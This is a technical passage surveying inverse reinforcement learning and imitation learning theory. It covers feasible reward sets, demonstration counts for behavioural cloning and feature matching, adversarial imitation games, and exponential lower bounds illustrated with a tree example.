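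### What the data cannot determine

Pessimism makes planning safer but doesn't recover the missing information. For example, suppose an episode starts at an entrance and lasts two steps. Action a always leads to room X, action b always leads to room Y, and the expert plays a. All the data come from the expert, so room Y never appears in them. For simplicity, the agent can't return to the entrance, and the reward in each room is the same for both actions.

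Let x and y be the rewards in the two rooms, and let w be the extra reward for playing b instead of a at the entrance. The expert is optimal when

x ≥ w + y.

The learner has never seen b, so for all it knows b could lead to X as well. In that case the condition would be

x ≥ w + x, or simply w ≤ 0.

Both environments produce the same data, but their feasible sets differ. For example, the expert is optimal in the true environment but not in the alternative when w = 1/2, x = 1 and y = 0. No estimate can be arbitrarily close to both sets, so any algorithm fails in at least one of the environments with probability at least 1/2, however many episodes it has. Lazzati and colleagues use this argument to prove that the feasible set is not learnable when the data have gaps.

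Their own definition requires the expert to be optimal only from the start of the episode. Under this definition, they state the result for data that miss a state some policy can reach, but a missing action can be enough. At the original fork, the expert visits both rooms, but a learner that has never seen b can't rule out that b always leads left, which would make b better than a under the left-room reward. The fork is therefore a counterexample to the claim in the paper's appendix that nothing is lost when the data include every reachable state.

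### A subset and a superset

Lazzati and colleagues replace the feasible set with a subset and a superset of it that the learner can estimate. The subset contains the rewards that are feasible in every environment consistent with the data, and the superset contains those that are feasible in at least one. They prove that these are the largest learnable subset and the smallest learnable superset of the feasible set.

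In the example, a reward is in the subset if it satisfies both conditions above and in the superset if it satisfies at least one. Intermediate probabilities of reaching each room don't change these sets, because the condition changes linearly with the probability.

| w | x | y | Truly feasible? | What the data establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | feasible |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | yes | undecided |
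| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | undecided |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | no | not feasible |

Under the reward in the second row, the expert gives up 1/2 at the entrance to reach a better room. Expert data alone can never confirm this kind of explanation. Lazzati and colleagues prove that with only a deterministic expert's data, every reward in the subset assigns the expert's action at least as much reward as any alternative in the same state. They add that this brings IRL closer to behavioural cloning. A behaviour policy that sometimes takes b removes the limitation, because once the learner knows that b leads to Y, only the condition x ≥ w + y remains and the second row becomes certain.

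Zhao and colleagues use a stricter definition of feasibility that also covers states the expert never visits. Under this definition, the subset contains only nearly constant rewards if the data miss at least one state at every step. In the example, x would have to equal y, so the learner couldn't confirm even the reward in the first row.

### Estimating the two sets

IRLO, the simpler of Lazzati and colleagues' two algorithms, uses one dataset from a deterministic expert and another from a behaviour policy that sometimes takes the expert's actions. It estimates the transitions that appear in the data, treats these estimates as exact and lets all other transitions vary freely.

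The output is a test that the user can apply to any reward. A backward pass computes the highest and lowest possible Q-value for each action, assuming the best or worst next state wherever data are missing. The pass takes on the order of HS²A operations, the same as planning once in a known environment.

The error measure is a Hausdorff distance. To compare two rewards, it averages their differences, weighted by how often the behaviour policy visits each state and action, and takes the largest difference where there are no data. It adds these up over the steps and divides by the largest reward in absolute value, so the rewards don't need a fixed bound.

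If the behaviour policy covers Z combinations of state, action and step, IRLO needs on the order of H³ZS/ε² behaviour episodes when S is large compared with log(1/δ). Since Z is at most SAH, this is at most on the order of H⁴S²A/ε². The episode count also includes a term for finding all Z combinations, which grows as the rarest one becomes rarer.

The number of expert episodes doesn't depend on ε. The learner only has to see each state the expert visits once, because a deterministic expert always takes the same action there. If the rarest of these states appears in one episode in a hundred and δ is 0.01, about 460 expert episodes are enough, ignoring the omitted logarithms.

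With finite data, IRLO can still put an infeasible reward in its subset or leave a feasible one out of its superset. PIRLO prevents this with high probability by adding a margin for sampling error. It keeps a reward in the subset only if the expert's action under the least favourable plausible transitions is at least as good as every alternative under the most favourable ones. For the superset it does the reverse. The two sides of the comparison can use different transitions, which makes the sets looser than necessary but avoids an optimisation problem that is difficult in general.

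If the expert's dataset shows every state on the expert's path, the feasible set lies between PIRLO's two sets with high probability, even when there are few behaviour episodes. Fewer behaviour episodes leave more rewards undecided. In exchange, the bound on the number of behaviour episodes gains a term on the order of H⁶S/(ρε²), where ρ is the behaviour policy's lowest probability of visiting any state and action on the expert's path. For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, full coverage and ρ = 0.01, this term is about 1,000 times larger than IRLO's main term. Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bound, so it isn't clear how much of this increase is necessary.

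### Using the results

RLP takes values and penalties from the user and returns a reward that is safe to plan with in the original environment. PIRLO instead takes a reward, which may come from another IRL algorithm, and classifies it as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues ran this check on highway driving data with human-interpretable rewards.

The second row of the table shows what RLP does with an undecided reward. The true reward at the entrance is 0 for a and 1/2 for b, which corresponds to values of 1 for the entrance, 1 for room X and 0 for room Y, with a penalty of 1/2 for b. RLP has no examples of b, so it makes the maximum deduction and gives b a reward of −1/2 or less. The agent plays a, which is correct in this environment. If b later led to room X as well, b would be the best choice under the true reward, but the agent would keep playing a and lose 1/2 per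 episode. More expert data wouldn't correct this. PIRLO would have reported the reward as undecided, but it wouldn't have chosen an action for the agent.

Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for using RLP's rewards in a different environment, with bounds that depend on how similar the new environment is to the original.

Lazzati and colleagues object that RLP makes the expert only approximately optimal, even though some rewards make it exactly optimal whatever the transitions are. Their example assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. This reward belongs to the subset, but it is a version of the habit reward and gives no information about what the expert wants. Exact certainty is therefore much more useful when the dataset also shows what happens after actions the expert avoids.

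RLP, IRLO and PIRLO keep separate counts for every state. Kim and colleagues instead fit parameterised reward and value functions to fixed datasets from several imperfect demonstrators, which makes the feasible-set approach usable when there are too many states for separate counts. When no explicit reward is needed, they reduce computation by fitting the advantage function directly.

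## Demonstrations needed to match an expert

A learner that only needs a near-expert policy does not have to identify the reward. The number of demonstrations it needs depends mostly on its prior information, such as the features that determine the reward, the transition dynamics, or a set of policies that includes the expert's.

### Matching average features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1. In driving, the features might indicate which lane the car is in or whether it has collided with something. The learner knows the transition probabilities but not the weights w, whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ. The expert doesn't have to be optimal.

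Since the reward is linear in the features, so is the value of a policy:

V(π) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If a policy's totals are within ε of the expert's totals μ_E in Euclidean distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

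A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations earns the same expected reward as the expert under all permitted weights, so the learner doesn't have to find the right ones. At the fork, suppose one feature marks the left room and another marks the right. The expert reaches the left room with probability 3/4, and any policy that does so with the same probability earns what the expert earns, whether the left room is worth 1, −1 or 0. Like copying the expert, matching features guarantees nothing once the odds are swapped.

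To match the expert, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It solves the RL problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to its list and repeats. When no weights give the expert a margin above the tolerance, it mixes the listed policies to bring their average features as close as possible to the expert's.

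The demonstrations therefore only have to determine k averages. After multiplication by 1 − γ, each total lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With m demonstrations, the chance that a given average is off by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m), and the chance that any of the k averages is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) keeps the Euclidean error in μ_E below ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the imperfect match. The failure probability is then at most δ if

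m ≥ (2k/((1 − γ)²ε²)) log(2k/δ).

In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent moves around a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region. The discount factor is 0.99, so total rewards can reach 100. For ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. A learner that copied the expert's actions needed far more, because it had to learn separately what to do in each of the 16,384 squares.

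Much of the dependence on k is avoidable. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the task as a zero-sum game between a policy and a reward, and their bound is

m ≥ (18/((1 − γ)²ε²)) log(2k/δ)

when the other approximation errors are zero. Because the absolute weights sum to 1, the loss can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, so the combined Euclidean error doesn't matter. In the grid example this gives about 14,000 demonstrations. Syed and Schapire believe that the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Their own algorithm can also outperform the expert if the learner knows which features are good and which are bad.

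### Copying actions and compounding errors

Matching features can ignore information about the expert's actions. If 7 of 10 demonstrations at the fork end in the left room, a learner that matches this frequency plays b one time in ten, even though the expert played a in every demonstration. Under the left-room reward, this lowers the expected return by 0.05 per episode. Behavioural cloning would learn the correct action at the fork from one demonstration.

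Cloning is weak in states that the demonstrations miss. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out how much reward the learner loses as a result when rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The expert is deterministic, but its action in a state can change from one step to the next. The learner can't interact with the environment. It copies the expert in every combination of state and step that appears in the n demonstrations and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

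If the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p, all n demonstrations miss that state-step pair with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the demonstrations miss it and a new episode then reaches it is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(en) for any p, where e is about 2.72. Summing over S states and H steps, the probability of reaching any unseen pair is at most SH/(en). The learner behaves exactly like the expert until it reaches an unseen pair, and can lose at most H afterwards. Its average loss is therefore at most SH²/(en), so SH²/(eε) demonstrations are enough to keep this loss within ε. For 10 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 14,700 demonstrations.

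Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs on the order of SH²/ε demonstrations in the worst case. In their construction, the expert's action earns a reward and leads to a freshly drawn state. Any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the episode. Most draws produce one common state, and each of S − 2 rare states has probability 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of demonstrations. At any given step, each rare state is missing from the demonstrations with probability about 0.37, and the learner then has to guess the expert's action there.

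One factor of H arises because the learner can reach an unseen state at any of the H steps, and knowing the expert's action at an earlier step doesn't help. The other arises because a wrong guess loses all remaining reward, a problem known as compounding errors. A learner that errs with probability q at each step can lose on the order of qH², whereas it would lose only qH over H unrelated prediction tasks.

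The same lower bound applies even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits. Leaving the expert's path only leads to the dead end, where the expert's answers don't help.

Knowing the transitions reduces the number of demonstrations needed to the order of SH^(3/2)/ε with Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm MIMIC-MD. Their lower bound for this setting is on the order of SH/ε. MIMIC-MD copies the expert's actions in the states that appear in half of the demonstrations. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that its visit frequencies match those in the other half. The learner avoids the mistake at the fork because it never overrides an action it has seen. However, the matching step requires optimising polynomials of degree H, for which there is no efficient general method.

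Demonstrations from other experts can also make up for missing data from one expert. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic experts who weigh several objectives differently but act alike in most states. Its algorithm pools the data from states where it has seen no disagreement and clones each expert separately elsewhere. The target is a policy that no other policy beats by more than ε on every objective. Suppose there are 1,000 states, the experts disagree in 20 of them, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. Under the paper's bound, cloning one expert from its own data takes about 368,000 state-action pairs, but about 14,700 pairs from each expert are enough if 50 experts visit the common states equally often.

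### When the extra factor of H disappears

The H² bound holds even if the expert follows an unrelated rule at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume instead that the learner has a list of M candidate policies that includes the expert's. Cloning selects the candidate that gives the observed actions the highest probability. For a deterministic expert, on the order of H log(M/δ)/ε demonstrations are enough.

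Suppose all the candidates are deterministic, and one of them would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction q of the expert's episodes. The probability that it agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with all n demonstrations has q of at most log(M/δ)/n. Such a candidate loses at most H in an episode where it disagrees with the expert and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most H log(M/δ)/n. Counting episodes that contain an error, instead of adding up errors over steps, avoids the second factor of H.

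That factor can return through M. There are Aˢ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and their logarithm is S log A. If the rule can change at each step, the logarithm is H times larger and the bound again grows as H². For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, H log(M/δ)/ε is about 3,400 with a fixed rule and 56,000 with a changing one. (The earlier figure of 14,700 for a changing rule is lower because it limits only the average loss and doesn't depend on A.)

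The improvement therefore requires the expert's policy to share structure across steps, as it does when one neural network chooses every action. It also requires the list to contain the expert's policy. If the best candidate still errs with probability q per step, standard cloning can lose on the order of qH², no matter how many demonstrations it has.

Foster and colleagues also prove that on the order of H/ε demonstrations are necessary, even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. For example, suppose one episode in n starts in a rare state and stays there, and each step there earns a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. There is a substantial chance that this state never appears in n demonstrations, and a learner that guesses wrong loses H whenever an episode starts there. Knowing the transitions doesn't help. Neither does letting the learner query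 the expert during n episodes of its own, because the rare state may not appear in those either.

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward scaled to a fixed range. The loss did not increase noticeably with the horizon. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex policy, which corresponds to a larger M in the theory.

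### Experts that choose at random

For an expert that randomises, Foster and colleagues' bound is on the order of σ² log(M/δ)/ε² demonstrations for small ε, where σ² is the average squared advantage of the expert's actions, summed over the steps. Every algorithm needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case, even if it can interact. When rewards go up to 1 per step, σ² can be as large as H², so the requirement can reach H²/ε². It is 1/ε² only if the total reward for an episode is scaled to at most 1.

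A one-step example shows where the square comes from. An expert chooses between two actions with equal probability. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The learner has no information about which action gives the reward, so it copies the frequencies it sees. After 100 demonstrations, its estimate of the expert's probability is typically off by about 0.05, and its expected reward differs from the expert's by the same amount. Reducing this error tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

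The learner in this example is as likely to beat the expert as to fall short, so its average loss is zero. The example therefore doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, who prove that cloning a randomising expert has an average loss of at most about SH² log(n)/n. Runs that beat the expert offset runs that fall short when losses are averaged, but a PAC guarantee must bound the loss of a single run with high probability. Foster and colleagues think that the fast average rate is specific to environments with few states and actions.

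If the expert randomises only among equally good actions, σ² is zero and the number of demonstrations needed again grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² rate applies to experts that sometimes choose worse actions, such as Boltzmann-rational ones.

### What the learner gains from its own interaction

If the learner can explore the environment but can't query the expert, it can manage without knowing the transitions in advance. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* analyses one such algorithm, MB-AIL. It repeatedly picks a reward that favours the expert over the learner's recent policies, updates its model of the environment and plans for that reward. With Mᵣ candidate rewards, it needs on the order of σ_E² log(Mᵣ)/ε² demonstrations for small ε, where σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate.

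Cloning's bound contains the logarithm of the number of policies instead, so MB-AIL has the advantage when there are few plausible rewards and many plausible policies. With only one possible reward, the task is ordinary RL and needs no demonstrations. Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic and the environment is random. Its bound then grows as 1/ε, while MB-AIL's still grows as 1/ε² because σ_E² includes randomness in the transitions. The learner that saw 7 of 10 episodes end in the left room had this problem. Not every method that matches visit frequencies has the slower rate, although the paper describes the difference as fundamental. MIMIC-MD achieves 1/ε with known transitions by copying the actions it has seen.

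In the experiments, each method received 64 demonstrations on simulated robots. On the humanoid, the most complex of the three robots, the expert scored 5,885, MB-AIL 5,816 and cloning 343. On a two-legged walker, the expert scored 4,637, MB-AIL 4,170 and cloning 2,697. These are averages over only three random seeds, but the gap between MB-AIL and cloning on the humanoid is far larger than the variation between runs.

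### Asking the expert in the learner's own states

The learner can also interact with the expert by asking which action it would take in states the learner reaches. In DAgger, an older method, the learner imitates these answers and so learns to recover from its mistakes. Foster and colleagues show that the benefit depends on how much reward a mistake loses. If taking one wrong action and then following the expert loses at most μ, the bound for an expert whose policy changes at every step falls from SH² log(A)/ε to about μSH log(A)/ε. In Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, μ is close to H, so there is no gain. When the policy shares its structure across steps, the general bound improves only if μ is well below 1.

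A learner that chooses the states in which it queries the expert can do even better in special cases. Foster and colleagues extend their hard example with a state where the expert's action reveals its whole policy. The expert never visits this state, so it doesn't appear in demonstrations, and DAgger doesn't seek it out. A learner that deliberately visits it can match the expert after about log(1/δ) episodes.

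In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) identify a benefit that doesn't depend on the horizon. If two actions are equally good in each of S states, an optimal expert could be following any of 2ˢ deterministic policies. A cloning method has to work out which one, although the choice doesn't affect the reward. All of these policies have the same Q-function, so a learner that works with Q-functions can ignore the choice.

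The OVI algorithm starts with a set of candidate Q-functions that includes the expert's. It learns the policy one step at a time, beginning with the first. At each step, it runs the part of the policy it has already learned and queries the expert for an action in the states it reaches. It then alternates between finding the candidate under which the expert's actions outscore the policy's by the most and shifting the policy towards actions that score highly under that candidate. Because the earlier steps are already fixed, the states it trains on don't change while it learns each new step.

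Without expert queries, a learner can need many demonstrations even when there are only two candidate Q-functions. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems of this kind in which every offline learner needs on the order of S/ε demonstrations. An offline learner that picks an action different from the expert's but equally good can end up in a state that the expert never visited, and it has no data on what to do there. Even a learner that knows the reward exactly and can query the expert may need on the order of S/ε episodes, because the reward doesn't show which actions lead to the rewarding states.

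With rewards of up to 1 per step, OVI's guarantee requires on the order of H⁹/ε⁴ queries, which is about 5 × 10¹¹ for 20 steps and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. A variant needs only on the order of H⁵/ε² queries but must still run on the order of H⁹/ε⁴ episodes itself. In experiments on four small control tasks, Viano and colleagues used a simplified version with only ten rounds of queries. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was as large as the expert's, with 64 units per layer. They got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer.

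The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and ε is small.

| Target | Access besides demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-expert policy for any reward linear in k features, with discount γ | Known transitions | At most log(k)/((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| Near-expert policy, deterministic expert whose rule can change at each step | None, or expert queries | SH²/ε in the worst case |
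| Near-expert policy, deterministic expert whose rule can change at each step | Known transitions | Between SH/ε and SH^(3/2)/ε in the worst case |
| Near-expert policy, deterministic expert among M candidates | None | At most H log(M)/ε; at least H/ε in the worst case |
| Near-expert policy, randomising expert among M candidates | None | At most σ² log(M)/ε²; at least σ²/ε² in the worst case |
| Near-expert policy for all of Mᵣ candidate rewards | The learner's own episodes | At most σ_E² log(Mᵣ)/ε² |
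| Near-expert policy, small set of candidate Q-functions | None | At least S/ε in the worst case |
| Near-expert policy, small set of candidate Q-functions | The learner's own episodes, with expert queries | No advance demonstrations; at most H⁵/ε² queries |

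## Why solving the imitation game can take exponentially many interactions

A learner that doesn't know the transitions and has only episode access has to solve the inner-loop RL problems by acting in the environment. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert always turns left.

### Imitation as a zero-sum game

The game that Syed and Schapire set up for linear rewards also works for other classes of rewards. The policy player chooses a policy π, and the reward player chooses a reward f from a class that contains the true one. The score is

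J(π_E, f) − J(π, f),

where π_E is the expert's policy and J is a policy's expected total reward under f. The reward player wants a high score, so it looks for a reward that separates the expert from the learner. The policy player wants a low one. If a policy keeps the score at or below ε for every reward in the class, it also does so for the true reward, so it is a near-expert policy. Copying the expert exactly would make every score zero.

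Algorithms usually solve the game in rounds, but two players who only respond to each other's last move can cycle forever. Suppose an expert at the fork plays a four times in five, so that it reaches the left room with probability 0.65. The reward player can assign a reward of 1 to either room. If it rewards the left room, the learner's best response is always to play a, which reaches that room with probability 0.75. The expert now reaches the right room more often than the learner does, so the reward player moves the reward there, and the learner switches to b. The reward player then moves the reward back to the left room, and the cycle repeats.

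The remedy is to make one of the players a no-regret player, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This player takes all earlier rounds into account and changes its choice gradually. The learner's policies may still alternate, but a mixture of them matches the expert. At the fork, this mixture plays action a in 80% of episodes.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, distinguish two types of algorithm:

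- In a primal algorithm, the policy player is the no-regret player and the reward player gives a best response.
- In a dual algorithm, the reward player is the no-regret player and the policy player gives a best response. Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used method that adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's reward, is dual.

Both types of algorithm contain an RL problem. In a dual algorithm, the best response to a reward is an optimal policy for that reward, which is what RL computes. In a primal algorithm, a standard no-regret strategy also solves a full RL problem, finding the best policy for the average of all the rewards chosen so far, usually with a bonus for randomness.

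The published version of Syed and Schapire's algorithm is dual, although *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists it as primal. The reward player updates each feature's weight multiplicatively, and the policy player then finds a near-optimal policy for the weighted features. The number of rounds grows as log k for k features, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Even so, on the 128 by 128 grid from the previous section, with 64 features and ε = 10, the guarantee requires about 17,000 rounds, each of which involves solving an RL problem. Syed and Schapire assume known transitions, so these rounds take computing time but no interaction.

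### A tree with a trillion leaves

Swamy and colleagues' 2023 paper proves that the policy player can need exponentially many interactions when it has to learn by acting. In the paper's example, each episode starts at the root of a tree. Each of the A actions leads to a different new node, so there are Aᴴ leaves after H steps. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each reward function in the class is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, and the true reward is 1 at the expert's leaf. The expert's expected return is therefore 1, and any other policy's is the probability that it reaches that leaf.

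By the theorem, the primal and dual algorithms need on the order of Aᴴ interactions to find a policy that loses less than half of the best possible value. For the dual algorithm, this is because the policy player faces a fresh RL problem in each round, in which only one leaf gives a reward. Visiting any other leaf returns zero and gives no hint about where the reward is, so the player has to keep trying leaves until it finds the right one.

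The primal algorithm plans for an average of past rewards. The search for the best leaf is still exponential, even though this average can be positive at many leaves after several rounds. The reward player can choose the same leaf more than once, so after ten rounds one leaf might have an average reward of 0.3 while seven others have 0.1 each. A learner that has found one of the 0.1 leaves can't tell whether there is a better one without visiting the rest.

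In this game, the average helps even less than the proof allows. A reward at the expert's leaf scores 1 minus the learner's probability of reaching that leaf, while a reward at any other leaf scores zero or less. A best-responding reward player therefore chooses the expert's leaf every time until the learner reaches it reliably. Only the first reward, which the algorithm picks arbitrarily, can be elsewhere.

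With 4 actions and 20 steps, the tree has 4²⁰ leaves, or about 1.1 × 10¹². After a billion episodes, the learner has less than a one in a thousand chance of having found the right leaf. Reaching an even chance takes about 550 billion episodes, or 11 trillion steps. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would need about four months to run them.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem is a lower bound for certain algorithms, not for imitation itself. The expert turns left 20 times in a single demonstration. Because the tree is deterministic, a learner that copies these actions earns the full reward with no interaction. The proof works because only the reward player uses the demonstrations, so the policy player has to search the tree without them. Swamy and colleagues themselves describe the standard approach as reducing the relatively easy problem of imitating an expert to repeatedly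 solving the hard problem of RL.

Cloning cannot always replace the game, partly because its errors can compound over an episode. Learning value functions offline is not a safe replacement either, because some methods that derive a policy from these functions can fall short of the expert even with unlimited demonstrations, as Viano and colleagues prove.

With 4 actions and 20 steps, the tree has about 1.5 trillion nodes, each a separate state. Even an algorithm whose interactions grow in proportion to S would need trillions of them here, so the theorem is consistent with all the bounds in earlier sections that are polynomial in S. In an environment with a few thousand states, reward-free exploration avoids needing exponentially many interactions.

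For these algorithms, the tree does rule out a bound that is polynomial in A, H and the logarithms of the numbers of policies and rewards, with no dependence on S. In the example, the logarithm of the number of paths is only 28. The construction generalises one from Kakade's 2003 thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, which examines the same trade-off in ordinary RL. Many RL algorithms have guarantees that depend polynomially on the number of states. Some methods that sample sparsely from a simulator avoid this dependence, but the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the horizon.

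The proof also doesn't show that the learner must repeat this search in every round. When each reward function rewards only one leaf, the game is over once the learner finds the expert's leaf. To illustrate repeated searches, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree in which the reward player rewards the expert's leaf and one spurious leaf. If the learner's search ends at the spurious leaf, the reward player can move the extra reward to another leaf, and the learner has to search again.

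A learner that recorded where every branch leads would avoid the repetition. After one complete exploration, it could find the best response to any later reward by planning backwards through its record, with no further interaction, though each backward pass would still require computation over 1.5 trillion nodes. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) claim only that any such algorithm ends up solving a potentially hard exploration problem "at least once", rather than a full search in every round. Their claim includes algorithms that take only a small policy step in each round. Even if the reward player always chose the true reward, these steps would eventually have to lead to an optimal policy, and finding one can require exploring everything.

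### Competing only with the expert

For each reward, the learner only needs to do as well as the expert, even if a better policy exists. At the fork, the expert that plays action a four times in five earns 0.65 under the left-room reward, so the learner needs only 0.65 in that round, although 0.75 is possible.

Ren and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that over N rounds the policy player's total shortfall relative to the expert is at most R_π, and that the reward player's total regret, measured per step of the episode, is at most R_f. Then a mixture of the learner's policies loses at most

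R_π/N + H · R_f/N

under the true reward. To see why, take the average loss of the N policies under the true reward. It can't exceed their average loss under whichever fixed reward is worst for them in hindsight. Because the reward player has low regret, the rewards it actually chose were almost as damaging as that one, and the difference is at most the second term. The policies' average loss under the chosen rewards is their shortfall relative to the expert, which is the first term. The optimal policy for each reward never enters the argument.

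If the learner is on average 0.1 worse than the expert over 20-step episodes, and the reward player's average regret is 0.005 per step, the loss is at most 0.1 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.2. The learner therefore doesn't need the exponential search if it has an efficient way to perform nearly as well as the expert on average.

### Starting from the expert's states

With a simulator that can start an episode from any state, the learner can practise in states from the demonstrations. MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming), one of two algorithms in Swamy and colleagues' 2023 paper, uses this to choose a policy for each step, starting with the last. For step h, the learner starts in a state that the expert visited at that step, takes a random action and then follows the policies already chosen for the later steps. MMDP uses the results to solve a small imitation game in which the learner only decides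 how to act at step h.

In the tree, MMDP first places the learner one step away from the expert's leaf. Trying each of the four actions reveals which one reaches it. The learner then starts two steps away, and so on back to the root. For a 20-step tree, this takes 80 tries, totaling 840 steps of interaction. In the 2021 paper, Swamy and colleagues had already used a tree to contrast searching over Aᴴ complete paths with searching over AH single choices.

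The other algorithm, NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching), learns one policy for the whole episode. It picks the step at which to start at random and improves the policy over many rounds. For both algorithms, the bound on the interactions in each round is on the order of

H³A² log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε²,

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, and ε is the error of the learner's choice in that round. The number of states doesn't appear.

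The proof estimates the score of every combination of policy and reward from the same random actions. Each action has probability 1/A, so the estimate multiplies its results by A. An episode's total reward can be as large as H, so the averaged quantities can reach about HA. By Hoeffding's inequality, on the order of H²A² log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε² episodes are enough to estimate all the scores at once. Each episode takes up to H steps, so the bound on the total number of steps has a factor of H³. The small game divides its scores by H, and a proof that used this would need only a factor of H.

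MMDP needs H rounds. If its average error per round is ε, its policy loses at most εH². Setting ε = 0.5/H² therefore guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 in the tree, the same loss as in the lower bound. The table compares the resulting bound with an exhaustive search for A = 4 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants. The last column shows what MMDP would need if it tried each action once, which is enough because the tree is deterministic.

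| Horizon | Leaves | Steps to try every leaf | Published MMDP bound, all rounds | Steps if MMDP tries each action once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 220 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 9.6 × 10¹³ | 840 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1,860 |

At a horizon of 10 steps, the polynomial bound is about 19,000 times larger than the number of interactions needed to search the whole tree. Removing the unnecessary factor of H² still leaves it nearly 200 times larger. The published bound doesn't fall below the number for exhaustive search until the horizon reaches 22 steps. The algorithm's exponential speed-up is real even for short episodes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it there.

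### The price of expert resets

The loss of MMDP and NRMM can grow as εH², whereas playing the game with complete episodes gives a loss on the order of εH. These algorithms cannot avoid the quadratic growth. For example, suppose a learner walking along a cliff steps off the edge at the first step with probability 0.2, makes no other mistakes, and loses 1 at every step after a fall. Over 20 steps it loses about 4 on average. MMDP's error is 0.2 in the round for the first step and zero in the other 19, so the average error ε is 0.01 and εH² is 0.01 × 20² = 4.

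The linear bound wouldn't make this policy any better, because in complete episodes the same learner would lose 0.2 per step, and 0.2 × 20 is also 4. But complete episodes include the long stretch at the bottom of the cliff, so the error measured during training is 20 times larger and shows clearly that the policy still needs to improve.

Behavioural cloning has the same worst case and needs no interaction, but MMDP has an advantage when later mistakes are avoidable. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, in which the expert always stays in the middle row and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step moves down with probability 0.2. A cloned first step stays in the middle, and over 20 steps the learner loses 3.8 on average. MMDP trains the first step by running it with the flawed second one, so it learns to move up first, which is safer, and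 loses nothing.

The practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some episodes from expert states and the others from the usual starting point. Its loss is at most the smaller of the two bounds, which limits the damage from compounding errors if the learner does well in complete episodes. However, each bound depends on the error in one type of episode, and a small error on the mixture doesn't guarantee a small error on either type.

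The polynomial bound also relies on drawing starting states from the expert's visits. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, studies ordinary RL with resets that merely cover the environment, so that no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the resets do. Even when the policy class contains the optimal policy, every deterministic algorithm that outputs a policy from the class can need a number of episodes exponential in H to get within 1/8 of the optimum.

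In Li's construction, resets in the first half of the episode land equally often in four kinds of state. In one kind, the right actions raise the final reward. In another, they lower it by the same amount unless the learner also gets the whole rest of the sequence right. The two effects cancel on average, so the learner can't work backwards one action at a time, as it could if the resets landed only on the optimal policy's path. A stricter coverage condition, which limits how much any single action can concentrate the next state relative to the resets, reduces the exponent from order H to order √H.

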